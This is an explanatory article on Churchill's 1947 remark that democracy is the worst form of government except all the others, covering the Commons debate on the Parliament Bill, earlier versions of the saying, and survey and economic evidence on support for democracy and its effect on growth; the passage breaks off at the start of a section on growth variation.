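# Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except all the others, and the case for democratic procedure under uncertainty

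## What Churchill said in 1947, and who said it before him

People usually credit Winston Churchill with the remark "Democracy is the worst form of government, except for all the others." He used a version of it in the House of Commons on 11 November 1947, when he led the Conservative opposition. Political theorists have found a serious argument in it. They argue that because nobody can know in advance who will govern well, people have reason to keep a method of choosing and removing rulers even if it often gives them poor ones.

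Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament, has the remark in a longer form. Churchill told the House that many forms of government had been tried and would be tried "in this world of sin and woe", and that nobody claimed democracy was free of faults or always right. He continued, "Indeed, it has been said that democracy is the worst form of Government except ...". Most people who quote him stop there, but in the same sentence Churchill went on to the point he had been working towards. He said there was a broad feeling in the country that the people should rule, "continuously rule", and that public opinion "should shape, guide, and control the actions of Ministers", who are the people's "servants and not their masters".

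In the full sentence, Churchill offers the joke as a concession, and his main claim is that the people should rule. He also attributes the joke to someone else. The short version drops both the claim and the attribution, leaving an epigram for supporting democracy as the lesser evil. Political scientists later measured that attitude in surveys and named it after him.

### The Parliament Bill

Churchill was speaking against a short bill about the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, most of whose members had inherited their seats. Until 1911 the Lords could block almost any bill for good. In 1909 they rejected the Liberal government's budget, and after two general elections in 1910 the Liberals, with Churchill as one of their leading ministers, passed the Parliament Act 1911, which left the Lords with a power to delay. A bill that they rejected could still become law if the Commons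 passed it in three successive sessions, with at least two years between its second reading (the debate on a bill's principle) in the first session and its final passage in the third. The Lords could delay money bills for only a month. A bill to prolong the life of a Parliament still required their consent.

The Labour government that Clement Attlee formed after the 1945 election wanted to cut the Lords' power to delay bills from three sessions to two, and from two years to one. Herbert Morrison, the minister who moved the Bill, gave the reasons on the first day of the debate (Hansard, 10 November 1947). The Lords had a permanent Conservative majority, so a Conservative government could legislate for five years. A government of the left could count on only three, because the Lords could delay any later bill until after the next election. Legislative programmes had also grown since 1911. Labour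 was nationalising coal, electricity and gas, and could not fit everything it had promised into the first sessions of a Parliament. Morrison admitted that the Lords had behaved well since 1945 and called the Bill a precaution. As evidence that it was needed, he cited the Parliament of 1906, in which no government bill became law if the official opposition had voted against its third reading in the Commons.

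The Conservatives answered that nobody had asked for the change. David Maxwell Fyfe, who opened for them, pointed out that the government had praised the Lords' conduct only two months before, and that the Lords had made 230 amendments to the Transport Bill, 139 of them the government's own. He and his colleagues suspected that the real purpose was to get steel nationalisation through.

Morrison also teased Churchill about his view in 1910 that new and controversial measures from the second half of a Parliament should wait for a fresh decision by the electorate if the Lords rejected them. Morrison concluded that even in his Liberal days Churchill "appears not to have been a very good democrat". Churchill was at home with a cold, but he came in the next day against his doctor's advice. He said that the 1910 passage described exactly what he still thought, and he gave Morrison his own account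 of democracy.

### Majorities, planners and brakes

His explanation began with what winning an election entitles a government to do. Democracy, he said, is not "a caucus, obtaining a fixed term of office by promises" and then treating the people as it pleases. (A caucus here is a party machine.) He wanted a "constant relationship" between rulers and people. Part of his reason was that Britain has no written constitution, so a government with a Commons majority could propose anything, whether or not it had mentioned the matter to voters. The mandate, the idea that an election authorises particular laws, was "only a convention". By Churchill's account, the 1911 Act barred such a government from one thing, extending its own term past five years.

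He then objected to "super men and super-planners" who make the masses do what the planners think good for them, "without any check or correction". The famous remark followed almost at once, which suggests a connection, though Churchill did not spell one out. His complaint was that nobody could stop the planners when they were wrong. He did not claim that the voters were wiser, and he granted straight away that democracy is not all-wise.

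He then compared the second chamber to the brake on a car, which is one-sided by design because it prevents accidents caused by going too fast. Going too slowly is a matter for the engine, which he compared to the people's will. He said there ought to be "some modifying process" between "the chance vote of an election" and a permanent change in the structure of the state. He also said that no free country had managed without a second chamber. When Labour members called out Queensland and Norway, he conceded Queensland and dismissed Norway as not a very powerful state.

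The two-year delay was supposed to protect "the settled, persistent will of the people" rather than the electorate's "spasmodic emotions". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the people should "continuously rule". If public opinion should control ministers all the time, the delay obstructs it whenever the public wants a bill now. Churchill's position is consistent only if the delay is a way of finding out whether a wish lasts, and then it matters how long that takes. Terence Donovan, a Labour backbencher, asked whether the country would need two years to make up its mind if a government with no mandate for it decided to abolish road transport because of the slaughter on the roads. He argued that by-elections, public meetings, petitions and the press would tell ministers what people thought well within one year.

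The Home Secretary, Chuter Ede, found a different inconsistency. He read out Churchill's own account of democracy from 1911, in which the people choose representatives, "trust them and give them a fair chance" for a reasonable period, and then confirm or replace them. Ede said Labour believed this too. "And now", Churchill interjected, meaning that he still did. But giving a government a fair chance between elections differs from letting public opinion control it from day to day, and Churchill never said how much of the first he would give up to have the second.

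### The trouble with the brake

The most obvious objection was that Churchill was arguing for popular rule while defending the unelected House of Lords. He partly accepted this. He said that if the government disliked this particular check on its power, "certainly we are not defending it", and he offered to help reform the Lords. He also criticised Labour for leaving the hereditary chamber as it was and only shortening its veto, as though one year of hereditary obstruction were good socialist democracy and two years were "class tyranny".

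Closing the debate, Attlee quoted what Churchill had said of the Lords in 1909: "It is responsible to no one; it represents no one." He said the chamber worked as "a brake only on one wheel" and challenged the Conservatives to name a case in which the Lords had discovered the people's will while a Conservative government was in office. The government elected in 1935 had abandoned its mandate to support the League of Nations, he said, and the Lords had done nothing. Ede could recall one serious embarrassment the Lords had caused a Conservative government within living memory, when in 1933 they insisted on keeping the magistrates' power to order the whipping of young offenders.

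Churchill's concession considerably weakened his argument, which needs a body that can tell a lasting wish from a passing one. Peers with a permanent majority for one party were always likely to dismiss the other party's wishes as passing. His general point survives, since a reformed chamber or some quite different check could make the distinction, but it does not support the chamber under discussion.

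His 1947 position was only partly a reversal, though. Theakston (2007), a historian of British government, finds that Churchill called for the total abolition of the Lords in a Cabinet paper of February 1910, but stressed the need for a revising chamber with a power of delay in other papers that year. He was often more moderate in private than in public speeches. Saunders (2011), reviewing a book on British prime ministers and democracy, cautions that politicians have mostly talked about democracy while dealing with something more immediate, and have used the word to claim the right to define it. That caution applies to Churchill in 1947, when he was opposing a bill and trying to damage the government.

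Churchill lost the vote when the Commons defeated the Conservative amendment by 345 to 194, and the Bill went to the Lords. According to the history Ede gave in Hansard when he brought the Bill back in the autumn of 1949, the party leaders had met in early 1948 to look for a compromise and had come within three months of each other on the length of the delay. The talks failed, and the Lords rejected the Bill in June 1948 and again that September. The Commons then passed it a third time, and it became law in December 1949 as the Parliament Act 1949, without the Lords' consent, under the procedure Churchill had helped to create in 1911.

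Meanwhile, both sides kept claiming that the people were behind them. Churchill had told the House in 1947 that Labour would lose its majority if there were an election the next day. Ede boasted in 1949 that the government had not lost a seat at a by-election. Labour won the general election of February 1950 by a handful of seats and lost the next one, in October 1951. Churchill became prime minister again and kept the one-year delay.

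### Earlier versions, and later ones

Churchill was accurate when he introduced the remark with "It has been said." Richard Langworth, an editor of Churchill's sayings, concludes in *Churchill's "Democracy is the Worst Form of Government…"* that Churchill was quoting an unknown predecessor and deserves credit only for publicizing the line.

The closest earlier match found so far is in a report on adult education in Nova Scotia by Guy Henson, dated May 1946, eighteen months before Churchill's speech. Garson O'Toole (2023) identified it in *Saying*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Henson wrote that people commonly call democracy the most difficult form of government in the world, and that "it has even been called the worst form of government", with an exception for "all others which have been tried". Like Churchill, he was repeating something he had heard or read.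 Churchill is unlikely to have read Henson's report, and it is much likelier that both men had picked up a saying already in circulation. Nobody has shown where it began.

Fred Shapiro's *Yale Book of Quotations* points to an earlier writer, the surgeon, anthropologist and novelist Robert Briffault, and a 2016 column in The Chronicle of Higher Education treats Churchill's remark as a paraphrase of him. In *Rational Evolution* (1930), Briffault wrote that "Democracy is the worst form of government" and called it inefficient, clumsy and a triumph of folly and demagogy. He nevertheless argued that it is the only admissible social order "because it is the only one consistent with justice". His opening words match Churchill's exactly, but his argument differs because he never says that the alternatives have turned out worse.

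W. R. Inge, the Dean of St Paul's Cathedral in London, expressed Churchill's thought but not in his wording. In *Our Present Discontents* (1919) he allowed that one could defend democracy "not as being good, but as being less bad than any other". A reviewer in The Spectator (1919), who quoted the line that November, reasonably found the essay "interesting though doleful", since Inge went on to say that the upper class had never believed in democracy and that the working man had no respect for it.

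Plato is sometimes listed as the earliest source, but the resemblance is looser still. In the *Statesman*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC, the main speaker sorts constitutions by whether one person, a few or the many rule, and by whether the rulers keep to the laws. Among the law-abiding kinds, monarchy is the best and democracy the worst. Among the lawless kinds, democracy is the least bad to live under and tyranny the worst, because democracy divides power into shares too small to do anything great, good or bad. Plato therefore makes democracy the worst in one set of conditions and the best in another, while Churchill's saying makes it both at once. Above all of these Plato placed the rule of someone who truly knows how to govern, as Churchill's super-planners thought they did. In his *Politics*, Aristotle objected to this ranking that one bad constitution should not be called better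 than another, only less bad, which is very nearly Inge's phrase.

The saying came to be credited to Churchill gradually. One cabled report of the debate, the New Zealand Press Association's *Powers of Lords*, printed on 13 November 1947, includes his comments on the caucus and the super-planners and his jibe about being at anybody's mercy, "be it Hitler or Attlee", but omits the remark about democracy. Whoever shortened the speech did not think the remark worth including. Popik, in *Democracy is the worst form of government, except for all the others*, found an Ohio newspaper calling the short version "Winston Churchill's paradox" by September 1951, with no mention of an earlier speaker. A New Jersey paper kept "It has been said" in 1954, so the acknowledgement of an earlier source did not disappear all at once. Even the International Churchill Society (2016) ends its quotation at "from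 time to time", leaving out the part about the people ruling, and has "except for" where Hansard has "except".

People also commonly credit Churchill with remarks about democracy that he never made, and Langworth's *Fake Churchill Quotations* lists them. The best known of the doubtful ones is that the best argument against democracy is a five-minute conversation with the average voter. No one has found it in his speeches or writings. He did say in the Commons in October 1944 that at the bottom of all the tributes to democracy stands "the little man, walking into the little booth, with a little pencil".

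### Churchill's own doubts

The invented line has lasted partly because it resembles things he did say. In 1912 he said of plans to extend the vote that there were enough ignorant voters already. Theakston quotes him writing in 1927 that the reform of 1918, which gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women, had brought in "a whole mob of the worst class of voters". During the 1930s he argued that Britain had gone too far and too fast towards democracy and needed to "retrace our steps". Theakston nonetheless holds that Churchill remained committed to parliamentary government, and that he wanted a better-informed electorate and more checks on a bare majority, much as in 1947.

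Churchill's doubts about democracy went deeper outside Britain. Addison, in *The Political Beliefs of Winston Churchill*, finds that Churchill's instincts were "for order and oligarchy", and records that in 1922 he opposed democratic institutions for India because he thought "backward races" had no capacity for self-government. In the 1947 speech, he spoke of a feeling "in our country" that the people should rule. India had become independent three months earlier, despite his long opposition.

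None of this weakens the remark as an argument. If anything, it makes Churchill's concession more believable. He did think democracy was flawed, and as prime minister in the 1950s he used to call it "an appalling muddle". His reasons for keeping it did not depend on admiring what it did.

### Procedure and output

Briffault is judging democracy's results when he calls it inefficient and foolish, and its procedure when he calls it just. The *Chronicle* column drew a similar distinction about the referendum of June 2016, in which British voters chose to leave the European Union by 51.9 per cent to 48.1. It predicted that the decision would do immediate and massive damage. But it also noted that an elected government had enacted the referendum by law, and questioned how anyone could deny people in depressed northern cities the right to vote in it.

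Democratic procedure is the set of rules by which citizens choose and remove governments and settle disputes through free elections, majority votes and open opposition. Its output is the resulting laws, policies and leaders. Such procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results, since a dictator may issue a sensible law and a fair election may put incompetent leaders in office.

Someone who thinks the output poor can still have reasons to keep the procedure, and the reasons need not be of one kind. Briffault's reason is that the procedure is fair, and it would stand however bad the laws turned out to be. The saying that Churchill repeated rests on a comparison of results, in which democracies have done badly and everything else has done worse. That is a claim about a long run of governments, so one disastrous ministry does not refute it. Evidence that some other procedure had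 a better run would. (The word "tried" protects the saying from rivals that have no record yet.)

The distinction is useful because people are uncertain which government would rule best. Someone who knew for certain would have little need of elections and could judge each possible government directly by its output. In attacking the super-planners, Churchill was objecting to people who believed they had that knowledge. Anyone who lacks it has to choose a procedure before seeing its results, and has to ask, among other things, what the procedure allows people to do if those results are bad.

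## Whether citizens support democracy as a lesser evil

In the 1990s, after communist rule collapsed across Central and Eastern Europe, researchers studied whether citizens there supported democracy as a lesser evil, the attitude in Churchill's remark. Few people were happy with the new governments, so most of the new democracies had poor prospects if citizens supported democracy only when it pleased them.

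Richard Rose, a political scientist at the University of Strathclyde, based what he called the Churchill hypothesis on the remark. It predicts that people will stand by a flawed democracy if they have lived under something worse. In *Testing the Churchill Hypothesis*, Rose and Mishler (1996) pointed out that everyone in a post-communist society had lived under at least two regimes and could compare them, which most people in an old democracy cannot do. They held that the hypothesis does not apply in a country that has never tried democratic institutions, because its people cannot make the comparison either.

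### Asking about real alternatives

The standard survey question can't show whether people support democracy as a lesser evil. The European Commission's pollsters had long asked people how satisfied they were with the way democracy was developing in their country. In spring 1994 only 19 per cent of Italians were satisfied, against 79 per cent of Danes, and in late 1993 the average for nine post-communist countries was 29 per cent. But a dissatisfied person may want a better democracy or none at all, and may have liked the previous regime even less. Rose (2002), in *Medidas de democracia em surveys*, argued that a proper test has to ask people to compare regimes they have known, each taken as a whole with its faults, and let them say they dislike both.

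The New Democracies Barometer, run by the Paul Lazarsfeld Society in Vienna, asked people to rate the old communist regime and "our present system of government, with free elections and many parties" on a scale from −100 to +100. The question left out the word "democracy", which people understand in many different ways. The third round, in 1994, covered Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovenia, Belarus and Ukraine. On average, 53 per cent gave the present system a positive score and 46 per cent gave the communist regime one. Among Czechs, 78 per cent rated the new system positively and 23 per cent the old one. In Hungary, more people approved of the old regime (58 per cent) than of the new one (51 per cent).

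Interviewers then asked the same people about five other ways of running the country. The table shows the share who agreed, strongly or somewhat, that each would be better.

| Alternative | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to communist rule | 18% | Czech Republic, 7% | Bulgaria, 35% |
| Army rule | 10% | Czech Republic and Hungary, 2% | Romania, 18% |
| A strong leader instead of parliament and elections | 32% | Czech Republic, 16% | Bulgaria and Ukraine, 45% |
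| Return to monarchy (not asked in Slovenia) | 8% | Slovakia, 1% | Bulgaria, 19% |
| Experts, not government and parliament, taking the main economic decisions | 72% | Romania, 56% | Slovakia, 89% |

About four people in five declined to endorse a return to communism, nine in ten declined to endorse army rule, and two in three declined to endorse a strong leader. Many more people thought well of the communist past than wanted it back. Rose (1995), in *Mobilizing demobilized voters in post communist societies*, found that even among former members of the Communist Party and its affiliates in six of these countries, only 18 per cent favoured a return to communist rule, against 14 per cent of people with no family tie to the party. Some of this reluctance may be realism, since the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact, which had propped up the old regimes, no longer existed.

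Rose and Mishler then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together. People who wanted communism back were also more likely to want rule by the army or a strong leader, so the three answers form a single scale of support for authoritarian rule. In his later paper, Rose added a fourth item, approval of suspending parliament and abolishing the parties. Support for monarchy and support for expert rule each fell outside this group.

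Rose infers, probably correctly, that the people who wanted experts were asking for competent government and did not want a "PhD on horseback" to seize power. Still, 72 per cent said yes to experts deciding in place of parliament, an arrangement close to the rule by super-planners that Churchill attacked in 1947. An elected government can hand decisions to experts and take them back, but respondents were not told whether decisions given to these experts could be taken back.

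Estimates of how authoritarian these publics were vary with the measure used. In the working-paper version of their study, Rose and Mishler found that only a sixth supported an authoritarian alternative. Yet on Rose's four-item scale, 48 per cent rejected every undemocratic option, 27 per cent endorsed one, and the remaining quarter endorsed two or more. Using a different classification and surveys from 1998 to 2001, Fuchs and Roller (2012), in *Learned Democracy*, counted about half the respondents in five Central and Eastern European countries as non-democrats. They concluded that most of the region's democracies were not yet secure.

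The best evidence for the hypothesis is Rose's finding that people who rejected the undemocratic alternatives were hardly any more likely than others to approve of the present system. Hungarians, for example, gave their new system an average score of only 1, and only Belarusians and Ukrainians scored theirs lower, but Hungarians ranked second in rejecting the alternatives. Rose and Mishler found that the political legacy of the past influenced people's rejection of authoritarian rule more than the current government's performance, economic attitudes or national culture did. We would expect this pattern if people supported democracy because they disliked what they had known before.

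### The retest in East Asia

In *Democracy as a Lesser Evil*, Shin and Wells (2004) criticized Rose and his colleagues for treating any preference for the new regime over the old as lesser-evil support. Someone who rates the present system at +60 and the previous one at +20 prefers the present system but regards neither as an evil. By their definition, people see democracy as a lesser evil only if they rate the present system below the midpoint of the scale and the previous one even lower.

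They applied this to a survey of 2,016 South Africans in 2000 and one of 1,058 South Koreans in 1997. A quarter of the South Africans and 54 per cent of the South Koreans rated their present system below the midpoint. Most of these critics thought it worse than the regime it had replaced. Only 7 per cent of South Africans and 5 per cent of South Koreans held Churchill's view.

Shin and Wells also scored each person's support for democracy from four questions, two about democracy and two about authoritarian rule. Among lesser-evil perceivers, 53 per cent in South Africa and 67 per cent in South Korea were supporters. Among those who thought the present system bad and worse than the last one, the figures were 29 and 53 per cent. This fits the hypothesis, though the Korean lesser-evil group had about fifty people. Support was highest among those who thought the present system good and better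 than the last one, at 70 and 75 per cent.

Among South Koreans who thought democracy was performing badly, and worse than military rule had, 53 per cent supported it anyway. Neither satisfaction nor a comparison with the past can explain their support, so they presumably had some other reason, perhaps one like Briffault's, that democracy is just.

Shin's *Do East Asians Perceive Democracy as a Lesser Evil?* (2009) repeated the exercise with surveys from five new East Asian democracies. Small minorities saw the current regime as a lesser evil, and a large majority of those people did not fully support democracy. Shin concluded that the notion has limited use for studying how ordinary citizens take to democracy. The second finding is less damaging to the notion because full support is a demanding standard. In the 2004 study, only about a quarter of all respondents in either country gave the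 democratic answer to all four questions.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Rose counts anyone who rejects the alternatives, whatever they think of the present system, while Shin counts only people who think badly of it. In the New Democracies Barometer, 35 per cent gave the present system a negative score, so Shin's category could have included at most about a third of Rose's respondents. Shin takes Churchill's phrase "the worst form of government" literally, but Rose comes closer to "all those other forms" because he lists several alternatives, while Shin compared the present system with a single predecessor.

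The countries had also left behind different kinds of rule. Communism in Eastern Europe came with Soviet control and, in several countries, repression that lasted until the regimes fell. South Korea escaped poverty under authoritarian rulers, and Shin and Wells suspect that many Koreans were still nostalgic for that kind of rule. Wells, in *Challenge and Change in East Asia*, reports the same nostalgia in three of the six East Asian democracies that the region's barometer survey covered. If people support democracy because they remember something worse, this kind of support should be less common where the past was less bad. The East Asian results therefore count against the hypothesis as a general explanation of public support, but they fit fairly well with the narrower claim that bad memories lead people to support democracy.

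### Churchillian democracy in Latin America

Latinobarómetro, a Chilean organisation that has surveyed Latin America since 1995, asks people whether they agree that "democracy may have problems, but it is the best system of government", a question it names after Churchill. According to its report *La democracia resiliente* (2024), 68 per cent agreed in 2002. Agreement rose to 79 per cent in 2013, fell to 63 in 2020, and recovered to 66 in 2023 and 69 in 2024. In 2024 agreement ranged from 47 per cent in Bolivia to 87 per cent in Argentina.

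The item named after Churchill matches his remark only loosely. It uses "best" where he used "worst", and people who think democracy is splendid can agree with it as readily as those who think it is merely the least bad system. Latinobarómetro treats the answers as a measure of diffuse support. On its stricter question, whether democracy is preferable to any other kind of government, 52 per cent said yes in 2024. Another 25 per cent said the type of regime made no difference to people like them, and 16 per cent said an authoritarian government could sometimes be preferable.

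Combining two survey answers gives something closer to lesser-evil support. In Latinobarómetro's *Informe 2023* (2023), 66 per cent called democracy the best system and 69 per cent were dissatisfied with how it worked in their own country, so at least 35 per cent of the sample must have given both answers. (The same arithmetic refutes Latinobarómetro's comment that dissatisfied democrats hardly exist. Even on the stricter question, 48 per cent preferred democracy that year, so at least 17 per cent both preferred it and were dissatisfied.) The 35 per cent is far more than Shin found, but being dissatisfied is a milder judgement than calling a system bad, and some of these people may admire democracy in general and blame their own politicians.

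Another series has moved the other way. In 2002, 44 per cent of Latin Americans said they would not mind a non-democratic government coming to power if it solved problems. By 2023 the figure was 54 per cent, and a press release that Mediabanco (2024) carried gives 53 per cent for 2024. Since 69 per cent called democracy the best system in 2024, at least 22 per cent must have agreed with both statements. They hold a kind of lesser-evil view, but would accept losing democratic procedure if the new government solved problems.

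Strong support for democracy can coexist with broad openness to non-democratic government, as in El Salvador. In 2023, 80 per cent of Salvadorans called democracy the best system and 64 per cent were satisfied with it, the highest figure in the region, yet 63 per cent would not have minded a non-democratic government that solved problems. Their president, Nayib Bukele, had cut violent crime through the mass imprisonment of suspected gang members, and Latinobarómetro judged that he had already broken the integrity of Salvadoran democracy. Many of his supporters presumably use "democracy" to mean a popular government that gets things done, whether or not voters could remove it.

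*Tendencias 2025 en América Latina* (2025) cites the 2025 Democracy Perception Index, an international survey in which more than two thirds of people worldwide thought it important to live in a democracy. The answers cannot distinguish people who admire democracy from those who consider it the lesser evil, because the question includes no alternative and involves no trade-off. Living under an elected government does not show that people admire democracy either. UNDP's *The Democratic Challenge of Turning Disenchantment into Progress* (2026) reports that more than four in five people in Latin America and the Caribbean live under governments that voters chose, but its title suggests that disenchantment is still the problem.

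### Stable support and a true remark

In repeated surveys across Latin America, the share of people who prefer authoritarian government has stayed between 13 and 19 per cent since 1995, through booms, slumps and a pandemic. Support for democracy in single countries varies much more. Between 2023 and 2024, around presidential elections, it rose from 35 to 49 per cent in Mexico and from 62 to 75 per cent in Argentina. Support is also somewhat higher among people who approve of the current government (56 per cent) than among those who disapprove (48 per cent), who have to tolerate a government they dislike until they can vote it out.

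Steady public support alone does not keep a democracy alive. In 2013, 87 per cent of Venezuelans preferred democracy to any other form of government, well above the figures for Uruguay and Argentina, but Latinobarómetro now counts Venezuela as a dictatorship. In 2024, just after Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in an election the opposition had won, the Venezuelan figure was still 60 per cent. Latinobarómetro accepts the political scientist Adam Przeworski's warning that nobody knows how well such surveys predict which democracies will fail.

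Surveys of citizens cannot establish that the remark is true, because it compares the records of governments everywhere, and even the most experienced people in post-communist Europe had lived under only about six regimes. Rose is right that a Pole in 1994 was better placed than a Dane to compare communism with free elections. But the Pole knew only Polish communism and a few years of Polish democracy, and people with similar histories disagreed. Hungarians rated the old regime above the new one, while Czechs did the opposite. These ratings show how people judged the regimes they had lived under. Judging whether democracies have done less badly than the other forms of government people have tried requires evidence of what those governments did.

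## The comparison the remark makes, and what the record shows

The saying that Churchill repeated is an argument for choosing democracy because it is the least bad form of government that people have tried. It compares governments with one another rather than with an ideal that none of them meets.

Comparing real governments with one another guards against the mistake that the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana approach in 1969. People find a fault in an existing arrangement and conclude that an alternative must be better, without asking how the alternative would work with fallible people running it. A critic who points out that voters know little about policy has found a real fault in elections, but has not shown that kings, generals or party committees do any better. Leaving out untried forms is a similar precaution, since a scheme that exists only on paper has no record of failures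 to compare.

Choosing the least bad form of government also requires a standard for comparing them, and the remark does not give one. Someone who cares most about personal freedom will rank governments differently from someone who cares most about steel output. Economists have often compared governments by income, which is a demanding test for democracy because economic growth is what people most often credit to dictators.

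Even if every step of the argument is sound, its conclusion is modest. The least bad of several poor options can still be poor, so it does not follow that democracy is good. Nor does it follow that democracy is best everywhere, because a record covering many countries gives an average, and a particular country may have reasons to expect something different. The argument also gives no reason to doubt that an untried form could do better. In the 1780s, an adviser who counted only tried forms would have warned the Americans against elected government on a continental scale, because earlier republics had mostly been small and most educated people thought the ancient democracies had ended badly. The word "tried" therefore works best as a rule about the burden of proof, under which people with a new scheme should test it where they can reverse it, and others can wait for the results.

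### Two forms without a record

Sortition, or choosing legislators by lot, is the older of two proposals that show what this rule leaves open. Citizens of classical Athens drew lots for most public offices and for the Council of Five Hundred, which prepared the assembly's business, but no modern state has let people chosen by lot make its laws. The case for sortition is that a random sample resembles the public more than elected politicians do. A chamber of 500 drawn by lot from an electorate that is half female would almost always have between 45 and 55 per cent women, and its members would owe nothing to donors or party whips. Ireland has used a version of sortition for advice. Its Citizens' Assembly, whose 99 ordinary members a polling company recruited at random, recommended in 2017 that the country drop its constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a referendum the next year.

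The main objection is that nobody can vote such legislators out. They leave at the end of their term however well or badly they did, and a member who wants a job at a company with a stake in the legislation has no election to fear. This mattered little in Ireland, because parliament and the voters made the decision.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the other form, futarchy, in 2000. Its slogan is to vote on values and bet on beliefs. Citizens would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, perhaps combining income, health and leisure. For each proposed policy, traders would bet on what that measure would be if the policy passed and if it failed, and the bets on the outcome that didn't happen would be cancelled. The policy would become law if the prices clearly showed higher expected welfare with it than without it. Hanson argues that a single voter has almost no incentive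 to find out what a policy would do, while a trader can make money from knowing something others don't.

His critics object that these prices show which policies coincide with good times, not which policies cause them. If a building programme is likely to pass only when the economy is already strong, expected welfare "if the programme passes" will be high even if the programme achieves nothing. Hanson has replied that the distortion is small when traders know as much as the decision-makers. Another difficulty is that the markets would give no weight to anything left out of the measure of welfare. Some cryptocurrency organisations already govern themselves by such markets, but no state does. Neither proposal refutes Churchill's remark, which is not evidence against them either.

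### A gamble on growth

Choosing among the forms of government that have a record is difficult because each form can produce a range of governments, and people have to choose before they know which one they will get. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an autocracy will grow at 6 per cent a year for thirty years if it gets a good ruler and shrink at 2 per cent a year if it gets a bad one, with equal odds, while a democracy will grow at 2 per cent a year whoever wins. The average annual growth rate is 2 per cent either way.

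The table shows what income would be after thirty years, as a multiple of its starting value. It also includes a variant in which people can remove a bad autocrat after ten years and have 2 per cent growth for the remaining twenty.

| | Good ruler | Bad ruler | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 5.74 | 0.55 | 3.14 | 1.77 |
| Autocracy, bad ruler removed after ten years | 5.74 | 1.21 | 3.48 | 2.64 |
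| Democracy | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Anyone who goes by the average should take the gamble, because compounding makes the good outcome so large that the average is far higher than under democracy. The geometric mean (the square root of the two outcomes multiplied together) suits a more cautious person, who would see an even chance of doubling or halving their income as no better or worse than keeping what they have. By that measure democracy is slightly better than the gamble, but it would be worse if it grew at 1.9 per cent a year. Someone even more cautious, who gave extra weight to ending up poor, would find the gamble clearly unattractive.

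Being able to escape a bad ruler affects the choice more than caution does. If a bad ruler is gone after ten years, even the cautious person prefers to gamble on autocracy. The case against autocracy in this example therefore depends either on a fairly strong dislike of risk or on people being unable to escape a bad ruler, and autocracies usually give them no reliable way to do so.

These numbers make the choice a close one by design, and real autocracies and democracies may differ by more or less.

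### Democracy and income

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. The share of countries that were democracies rose from 31.5 to 64.1 per cent in that time, through 122 democratisations and 71 reversals. Average income per head was $8,149 a year in the democracies and $2,074 elsewhere. This gap is weak evidence that democracy raises income, because the things that made a country rich may also have made it democratic.

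Incomes usually dip just before a country democratises, which also complicates the comparison. "Dictatorships collapse when they're having economic problems," Acemoglu told MIT News. A new democracy therefore tends to begin in a recession and look poor for several years, whatever its government does.

To allow for this, the economists modelled a country's income as depending on its income in each of the previous four years, whether it was a democracy, a constant for that country (which absorbs geography and anything else that does not change), and an effect common to all countries in each year. They estimated that democracy raises income by 0.79 per cent in the first year. About 96 per cent of any gain carries over into the following year, so the gains accumulate. The long-run gain is the yearly effect divided by the share that fades each year, 0.787 / 0.037, or about 21 per cent, with a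 standard error of 7 percentage points. By their estimate, income is about 17 per cent higher after 25 years, which amounts to about 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year.

They reached similar figures in two other ways. First, they compared democratising countries with others whose recent incomes had followed a similar path. Second, they used only the democratisations that regional waves could predict, reasoning that such waves are less likely to reflect a country's own economic prospects. They also warned that becoming a democracy, in their sense, would not turn North Korea into South Korea, but would bring it closer to the average of the electoral democracies, which in 2010 included Bangladesh and Nepal.

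Other economists have reworked these results and reached both higher and lower estimates. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, argued that the standard estimators are biased in data of this kind and found a substantially larger long-run effect after correcting for the bias. Eberhardt (2021), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ from country to country and put the average gain at about 10 per cent. He also showed that dropping between 3 and 7 per cent of the observations makes the original estimates based on regional waves statistically insignificant.

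The most damaging reanalysis, Pesaran and Smith's *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026), dropped the assumption of parallel trends, which here means that all countries share the same underlying growth path apart from differences in level and temporary shocks. It instead let each country benefit to a different degree from worldwide technical progress. Using the 148 countries with at least 24 years of data, Pesaran and Smith first reproduced the original result, at 21.5 per cent. Without parallel trends, the long-run effect fell to between 4 and 6 per cent, depending on the version, and was at best marginally significant.

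The first-year gain did not shrink, though. In the simplest version it was 0.95 per cent, slightly more than before. But 16 per cent of any gain now faded each year instead of 4 per cent, so the long-run gain was only about 5.8 per cent (0.947 / 0.164). The economists therefore disagree mainly about how long the gains last. Pesaran and Smith's method may also miss part of democracy's effect. They accept that institutions can influence how well a country takes up new ideas, and if democracy works in that way, some of its benefit will look like a steeper national trend.

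The answer also depends on who draws up the list of democracies. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, ran the 2019 model with eight different lists. Autocracies did significantly worse with five of them, and the difference was close to zero with the other three.

Two surveys of the literature show how opinion has shifted. In 2008 Doucouliagos and Ulubaşoğlu pooled 483 estimates from 84 studies and concluded that democracy has no direct effect on growth, though it helps indirectly through education, lower inflation and political stability. Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni (2019), in *Does Democracy Cause Growth?*, pooled 2,047 estimates from 188 studies and found a positive direct effect, about a third as strong as that of human capital (people's education and skills). Most of the individual estimates were not statistically significant, but the share that were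 positive and significant rose from a quarter in the older studies to two fifths in those after 2005. The pooled estimates are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the studies reuse many of the same countries and decades.

This work as a whole makes it likely that democracy raises income a little on average, and it gives little support to the view that democracy lowers income. In *Playing the long game*, Knutsen also reads the best recent evidence as favouring democracy, while accepting that there is no consensus. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that the effect did not depend on a country's initial income but was larger where more people had secondary schooling, and Colagrossi and colleagues found that results varied across regions and decades. Because the effect varies, the saying cannot support the claim that democracy is best everywhere.

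### How much growth varies

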